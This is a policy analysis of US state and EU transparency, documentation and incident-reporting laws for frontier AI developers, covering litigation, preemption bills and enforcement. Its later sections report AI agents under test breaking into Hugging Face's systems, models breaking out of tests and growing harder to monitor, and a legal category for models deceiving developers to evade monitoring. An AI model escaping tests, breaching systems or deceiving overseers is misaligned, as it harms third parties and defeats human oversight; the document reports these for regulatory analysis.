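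A company normally sends a summary every three months. In California it can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. New York and Illinois have copied the duty, but their regulators must agree to any other schedule. New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

California is better placed than New York to require this information. If a company develops a model in San Francisco and uses it only there, the model is not "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so the RAISE Act does not apply to it. That changes if employees in a New York office use the model. The text of the Illinois law has no such limit, but Illinois would find it harder to justify demanding information about work done entirely in California.

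A distant government also has less leverage over an unreleased model, because there are no sales of it to stop. It could threaten to restrict the company's other products, but it might not know that the internal model exists. California's leverage does not depend on sales, because its courts have jurisdiction over the company's offices, records and managers.

California can also get information from people who work there. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general. An employee fired for making such a report can sue in a California court. Illinois law has similar protections, but the state would have trouble protecting someone fired in San Francisco, and a foreign government would have even more trouble.

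A weakness of this duty is that it covers "any assessment", so the state receives only what the company chose to assess. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and it must follow that framework, but it still decides how thorough the assessments are.

People outside California also gain much less from a confidential summary than from a public report. SB 53's clause on sharing lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government but does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law lets DIGIT share such summaries with other government bodies. Another country may learn of a danger that could affect its citizens only if one of these states or the company decides to share the information.

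### Early compliance and the gaps that remain

Only California's law has been in force during 2026. Alston & Bird notes that it took effect on 1 January. Compliance audits under Illinois's law don't begin until 2028, so the early evidence shows more about what companies have published than about whether they keep their promises.

In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with the requirements of all three states, according to the guide on Mondaq. OpenAI also endorsed the bill. The framework supports the prediction that a company will write one document for several states.

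It is weaker evidence that the laws have made OpenAI more careful. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The main change for a company that already had a framework may be that it can no longer drop a commitment quietly. The law could matter more for a developer that had published little.

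*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before governments settle on stricter rules. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do, and governments then check the claims. According to the report, this avoids both locking in a bad policy too early and waiting until serious harm has occurred.

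The report also says California still has to decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, and that it needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. It calls for the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance very quickly. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in these questions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office. Their experience is relevant, but none of these organisations is a neutral judge of how well the law works.

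SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report problems, but it does not require an audit. A company might also avoid the law altogether by training a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

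New York is building some capacity to check what companies publish. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But DIGIT is very new. In September Hochul named its first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, and more staff were due to join in the following months.

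## Limits inside the United States: compelled speech and federal preemption

An American court might object when California makes a San Francisco company describe its safety tests, though a foreign government is unlikely to. The First Amendment limits what a government in the United States can make a company publish, and Congress can displace state laws on almost any commercial subject. Neither limit binds the EU or Britain, so a company can defeat a disclosure duty in the United States and still owe a similar one abroad. For example, X beat a California law about its content moderation in 2024 but lost its challenge to Ofcom's demand for moderation figures in 2026.

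### California's reports on moderation

California passed AB 587 in September 2022. It required social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year.

In the report, a company had to state whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and if so, how. A later amendment added the distribution of controlled substances. The company also had to describe its policies on these categories and give figures for each, such as how many posts it had flagged or removed, how often people had viewed them, and how often users had won an appeal. A company that left out something important could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

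X sued in September 2023. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, but a year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed his decision on the contested categories.

The two courts disagreed about which test to apply. The trial judge used the one from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio's rules required him to add that they might still owe court costs, and he did not. The Supreme Court sided with Ohio on that point. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make a business add facts to its commercial speech if the facts are uncontroversial, the disclosure reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception, and the burden is not excessive.

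Laws that compel other kinds of speech must often pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less intrusive rule would serve that interest. Few laws survive this test, so the court's choice of test often decides the case.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024), writing for the Ninth Circuit, applied strict scrutiny because the required reports were not commercial speech. Commercial speech usually proposes a transaction. In close cases, courts also ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The reports were not advertisements, and X had no economic reason to write them. X would also have had to explain, in categories the state had chosen, what it considered hateful or false, including whether it treated posts about election fraud as misinformation.

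California replied that it was asking only about policies the company already had. Smith thought this made little difference, because a state could otherwise demand almost any political opinion from a business by calling it information about the business. He suggested that users could learn enough if a company disclosed whether it moderated a category, without having to define the category. California did not argue that the law could pass strict scrutiny.

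Other courts may be more lenient. Appeals courts had applied *Zauderer* to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida. Smith distinguished those rules because they did not single out controversial categories. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, points out that the Supreme Court has increasingly signalled that all compelled corporate speech counts as commercial. That would bring more of these laws under the easier *Zauderer* test.

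The case settled in February 2025. California agreed not to enforce the provisions on the contested categories and paid about $345,000 towards X's legal costs. The duty to post terms of service remained in force, since X had not challenged it on appeal. The other reporting requirements also remained in force, including those on how automated systems enforce the rules and how the company handles users' complaints. The Ninth Circuit had not decided whether these reporting requirements were constitutional.

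### xAI and the training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends the law by comparing the summary to a list of ingredients. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover the datasets' sources and owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether the datasets include personal data or copyrighted work. Developers can keep the data itself and the model's weights secret. The law sets no penalty, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

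xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. It argued that the law compelled speech and that publication would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had not shown what was special about its own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

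That is still the latest ruling. xAI argued its case before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judge Bernal decided only that xAI had not justified emergency relief, so the law could still be struck down on appeal or at trial.

The Knight First Amendment Institute often challenges government restrictions on speech in court, but it supports California here. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

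The free-speech claim looks weaker here than it did against AB 587, because whether a company licensed a dataset is a factual question it can answer without taking a political position. xAI may do better with its trade-secret claim if it produces the evidence that was missing in March. California has reduced the risk of losing on that claim by asking for so little detail, but this also makes the summaries less useful. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, trained on a particular drawing may find the name of a dataset and the dates of collection, but the law does not expressly entitle anyone to a searchable list of works.

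### Whether a safety framework is fact or opinion

The safety frameworks and risk summaries that SB 53 requires fall somewhere between these two.

California could defend SB 53 as a law about products. A developer publishes the report when it releases a particular model, and business customers have an obvious interest in whether the model is safe. Developers were publishing such documents before the law required them, which suggests an economic motive. Whether a company tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons is a factual matter, as is the model's score. The framework describes procedures, much like the surviving parts of the AB 587 report. People who disagree about what counts as hate speech mostly agree that a chatbot should not help someone make a pathogen.

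A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that the same documents go beyond reporting test results. The law makes a company decide when a model becomes dangerous and explain its reasoning, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes a model escaping human control, which some researchers regard as an urgent danger and others as science fiction. A developer that does not believe in this risk would still have to explain how it manages it. SB 53 also requires a large developer to have a framework, whereas AB 587 let a company report that it had no policy on hate speech.

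The developer could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the Ninth Circuit in August 2024 blocked a California requirement that platforms write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material. California would answer that those reports were about speech, while SB 53 is about deaths and physical damage. But a language model's output is also text, so a company could argue that the state is making it assess the dangers of what its model writes.

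SB 53's requirement to disclose basic facts in the release report, such as the release date and supported languages, is the part of the law safest from a compelled-speech challenge, and the requirement to disclose test results is nearly as safe. The law is more vulnerable where it requires a company to judge how much risk is too much. Even there, California could make an argument it did not make for AB 587, that preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. It would still need to explain why a list of tests and results was not enough.

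If a court struck out only the judgements, people could still read the test results, but they might not learn which results would make the company hold a model back. That would remove much of the framework's value.

### Pork, pigs and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this doctrine the dormant Commerce Clause.

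The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating Iowa.

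The Supreme Court rejected the producers' claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state law is not invalid just because it has large practical effects elsewhere. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh those effects against the benefits inside the state, and four of the nine thought the producers deserved a chance to prove that the burden was too heavy.

New York's RAISE Act fits this ruling well because it is tied to activity in the state, much as the pork rule is tied to sales in California. Publishing a document that a company already owes to another state also costs far less than rebuilding a barn.

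SB 53 is more exposed because its text contains no such link. Gorsuch distinguished an older case in which the Court struck down an Illinois law that could control share sales between people with no link to Illinois. A French developer with no business in California could make a similar argument, but OpenAI could not.

### The executive order and the lawsuits

Federal preemption is a more direct threat to the state laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself, but a president can't do either by executive order.

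President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, therefore had to work indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order suggested interstate commerce as one ground for the lawsuits, but *Ross* has made that ground harder to win on.

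The Justice Department's best-known target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which xAI also challenged. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure for change, but they weren't the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original law because of doubts within the state.

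The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another route on 1 July, when it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling by late November.

The White House has also opposed a bill that had not yet become law, Utah's HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, later unseated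 a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to bring the proposal back.

### Three versions of a federal law

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to preempt state AI laws, but it has not managed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since tried to combine preemption with federal safety duties.

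| | June 2026 draft | H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those specifically targeting the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Those weaker than the federal law |
| Exceptions | General laws, common-law claims, rules on using or deploying AI | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state purchasing | Those more protective than the federal law |
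| Duration | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Full text not released by late November |

The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined the three-year freeze with federal publication, audit and incident-reporting duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

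On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would spare many of the state laws that the draft might have preempted, but it is a more serious threat to publication duties because it drops the draft's expiry date and covers those duties specifically. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the preemption clause targets. A state might still argue that a duty already in force is not one of the "new substantive obligations" the bill prohibits. California's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive, since they are not on the list.

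In return, the bill would give the federal government powers that none of the three states has. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were good enough, whereas the Illinois auditor checks only compliance. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let federal officials see a verifier's full report on request and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines for breaking the publication rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. States could no longer write these duties themselves, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules in court.

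The bill would also change which companies owe the fuller duties. It counts a developer as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI, while the state laws require yearly revenue above $500 million. A new developer that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would therefore owe the fuller duties under the bill but not under the state laws. A company that earns $600 million a year and spent $800 million on AI over the three years would owe them under the state laws but not under the bill.

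Some safety specialists thought this was a good exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Trahan's announcement on Capitol Releases, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a developer could make the same compelled-speech argument against the federal version.

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had not become law by early December and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

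The November elections have changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers and that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would displace only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump could veto the bill.

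### One national rule or many state rules

The technology industry's main argument for a national rule is that state laws can impose conflicting requirements on a company. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that conflicting rules cost small companies the most and could make some of them leave a state.

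CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of the three frontier laws, which overlap heavily and apply mainly to large companies.

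Expertise is a better argument for a federal rule on frontier AI. A state emergency office is poorly placed to judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Federal officials have access to that knowledge and can also negotiate with other governments. Fiefia, who wants states to keep most of their powers, agreed in the debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

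He and other state lawmakers object mainly to giving up their power before anything adequate replaces it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in a report carried by ArcaMax that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". States have passed laws during the debate in Congress, and later laws have improved on earlier ones. Illinois, for example, added an audit to the Californian model. State laws also give some protection if the federal government doesn't want to enforce its own rules.

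The states have the better case on publication duties for now. Few of the conflicts that would justify preempting their laws have appeared, and preempting them early would remove the only binding frontier AI rules in the country. That could change if states adopt incompatible safety standards.

Trahan's floor would protect states' stronger rules, but someone would have to decide which rules are stronger. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but of fewer companies, or a more detailed framework with lower fines. Developers and states would probably ask the courts to decide.

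## The EU AI Act's documentation duties for models made abroad

Congress could override California's frontier AI law but not the EU's AI Act. The 2024 Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical records, explain their models to business customers and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the duties would achieve little if they applied only to European companies.

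### Entering the EU market

Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first makes the model available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this can happen through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app with the model built in. A developer in Seattle comes under the Act when it sells access to an architect in Lyon.

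The Act applies more broadly to AI systems, the products that companies build around models, and covers a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, warns that a single piece of content generated in India and shared on European social media could bring the system's provider under the Act. The duties on models have a firmer basis, because the developer has offered the model in the EU.

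The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. Training must have taken more than 10²³ operations, and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, which is too narrow to count even if its training computation was ten times the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

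Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. Slaughter and May note that the representative must do more than receive correspondence. The rule resembles India's demand for a local compliance officer, but a company can meet the EU rule by hiring an outside firm. The Commission therefore gets a contact in the EU, but the rule does not require the company to keep assets there that the Commission could seize.

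### Who sees the documents

| Document | The public | Companies building on the model | The Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical file on the model's design, training, testing, data, computing and energy use | No | No | On request |
| Guide to the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Not required | Yes, without having to ask | On request |
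| Notice that a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold | Not required | Not required | Within two weeks |

Article 53 requires the first three documents, but only the training summary has to be public. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and use the Commission's template. Article 53 also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. National regulators that want the technical file have to ask the AI Office to request it for them.

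The public can learn much more about a model's dangers from the frameworks and risk summaries published under California's SB 53, while the EU's duties mainly require developers to give such information to the regulator.

As with California's confidential summaries, documentation held by the European Commission benefits outsiders only if the Commission uses it to make the company change the model or shares what it has learned.

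The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. It sets no minimum revenue for the provider. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as capable.

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks to the EU; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Only incident reporting is purely a transparency duty. For example, a company that finds its model can help someone attack a power grid must reduce that risk as well as document it.

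### The Code of Practice

A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. For the first year, the Commission offered to treat signatories that had not fully complied with the Code as acting in good faith.

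*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In both this choice and its later lawsuit against California's training-data law, xAI resisted disclosing how it builds its models.

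Signatures on the Code are weak evidence of the EU's leverage. Slaughter and May report that companies felt pressure from the AI Office and from seeing competitors sign. But the Code goes further than the Act in places, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so some companies may have had sound legal reasons not to sign. Meta's refusal shows that the EU could not make a large company accept its preferred method of compliance, but not that Meta could ignore the Act. A better test of the EU's leverage is whether companies comply when the Commission makes a formal demand.

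### What the Commission can do

The Commission has sole power to enforce the duties on model providers, and acts through its AI Office. It can demand documents and further information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can also start the process by complaining to the AI Office.

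The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The fixed sum is higher when turnover is below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. The percentage is half the Digital Services Act's, but the maximum fine is still far above the $1 million that California can charge for a violation.

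A company may not be able to avoid a fine by stalling. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules from October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as an authorised representative for AI companies. A law-firm note on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the press had already reported them on 26 August.

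One group of recipients developed the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The other group had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

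Reports disagree about how many companies are in each group. Euractiv and the note on Mondaq put more than 30 in the copyright group alone. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said that around ten companies were asked about safety and around 20 about copyright, as quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives a total of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen's figures roughly match that total, so the earlier reports probably gave it as the size of the copyright group.

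The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese companies. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) had listed DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office would monitor, but this does not show that DeepSeek received a request.

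The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request can receive a second, and the Commission can fine it for not answering that one. A company's response to the first letter is therefore better evidence of its willingness to cooperate than of the EU's power to compel it.

The public has seen few results. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act had already made companies hand over information, but he would not give details (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Chinese companies replied. That would be the most informative result, because some of those companies may have little business in Europe to lose.

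The Commission sent the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. As of early December, the Commission had fined no one under these rules.

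So the EU could get answers from two American companies within months, without the US government's help. Both have customers in Europe and had signed the Code, so they were among the easier cases.

### An open-weight model from a company with no EU office

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has a yearly turnover of €40 million and no office, staff or paying customers in Europe. It posts the weights of two language models online for anyone to download and use for free, along with details of their design. Because people in the EU can download the models, the start-up has placed both on the EU market.

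A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trained on). The start-up trained both models on 15 trillion tokens.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 400 billion |
| Estimated operations | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training summary and copyright policy | Required | Required |
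| Technical file, guide for other companies, EU representative | Exempt | Required |
| Notice to the Commission and Article 55 duties | Not required | Required |

The smaller model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the start-up must meet the full set of duties for the larger model unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most capable.

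If the start-up ignores all this, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million but may have no way to collect. An order to withdraw the model would also work poorly, because even if the start-up deleted its own copy, thousands of others could already be on computers in Europe and elsewhere. Ofcom had much the same problem with 4chan, except that blocking a website at least keeps most local users away from it.

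Because the model's weights are open, the Commission's AI Office can download and test it without the start-up's cooperation, and could warn European companies about what it finds. But the Office would not learn what data the start-up used or which dangers the start-up noticed during training.

European companies that build on the model could put some pressure on the start-up, since they may need its documentation for their own products. But most of them would not have to supply the missing documents themselves. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the larger model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a typical adaptation needs. Even above the threshold, the company would only have to document its own changes.

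The start-up could instead explicitly exclude the EU when it releases the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer who does this is not responsible if someone else builds the model into a product for the EU market. The duties would presumably pass to whoever sold that product. The Commission could easily fine a seller in Munich, but that company would not know how the start-up had trained the model.

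### A model that stays inside the company

If an American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets only its own staff use it, whether the AI Act applies depends on what the staff do with it.

If researchers only experiment with the model, it probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about how this exclusion applies to a test that causes harm in the EU.

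The company might also use the model to decide which European customers' accounts to close. According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The full duties would then apply, even though Europeans could not use the model themselves.

The outcome is less clear if the model writes much of the code for an app that the company sells in Europe. The company could argue that the model was not essential because its engineers could have written the code more slowly without it. The Commission could answer that the company relied on the model anyway. The guidelines do not bind courts, so either side might win.

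Even where the Act applies to an unreleased model, the Commission, like any distant government, has no sales to stop and may not know that the model exists. A company that believes its model is outside the Act has no reason to report it.

California's reporting duty for internal models applies whether or not they serve customers, so it avoids this dispute. The EU's best chance to learn about an internal model may come later, if the company uses it to build a second model and sells that one in Europe. The company would then have to assess risks arising from the second model's development, which could lead the Commission to ask about the first.

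### Whether EU documentation has spread

There is little evidence that developers have adopted the EU's documentation as a worldwide standard, and some have not yet adopted it even in Europe. In August 2026, a year after the duty began, the Commission was still writing to companies that had not published a training summary, and Euractiv reports that many others had disclosed very little. Some of the gaps may be lawful, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

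When a company does publish a summary, the EU's requirement may not be the only reason. California's training-data law also requires one, so a company may now be publishing the same facts to satisfy both governments.

The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that the Act has a wider influence. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those mentioning the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Many of these companies may mention it simply because they do business in Europe. Mentioning a law also takes little effort, and the article itself accepts that influence is not the same as impact.

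The clearest case of worldwide adoption involves a related duty in Article 50, which requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. Anthropic built a text watermark into its models worldwide and linked the decision to the Act. Slaughter and May suggest that it may have wanted to avoid the large amount of computing needed to run a separate model for Europe. A company can send a technical file to Brussels without that extra computing, so the watermark is weak evidence of whether a company would give the same file to anyone else.

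Slaughter and May calls the overall evidence for a Brussels effect "mixed". South Korea has enacted a law with some features similar to the EU AI Act's, and Brazil has proposed one, while the UK, China and the US federal government have taken a lighter approach.

### The sceptics' case

Many critics doubt that the EU can check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing use and test results. Slaughter and May add that outside testing before release, which some industry leaders now support, could be stronger than rules that leave most testing to the developer.

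Their briefing also criticises the 10²⁵ threshold. A developer can train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" and pass on many of the teacher's abilities. The compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, so a dangerous student could fall below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but only after noticing it.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in the autumn. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few. The Commission's willingness to confront American companies is also in doubt after President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" them when it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July.

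Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". The Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office and is building secure facilities where it can test models itself. These steps address part of the criticism, and the EU can take them without anyone else's agreement.

The Commission can't test a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, unless it gets access. According to KFGO, the Commission said at one stage that OpenAI had offered access to its model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but a fine is of little use if the company's own government forbids it to hand over the model.

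## Incident reports: who was told about the 2026 AI agent breaches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. European Commission officials said OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before it told the public. California, OpenAI's home state, had required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January, but state officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

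Unlike a duty to publish a safety framework, a duty to report incidents applies only when an event fits the law's definition. The company is usually the first to judge whether it does, and the report normally goes to one authority in confidence. How much a government learns therefore depends heavily on how it defines an incident.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. A developer must report if:

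- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

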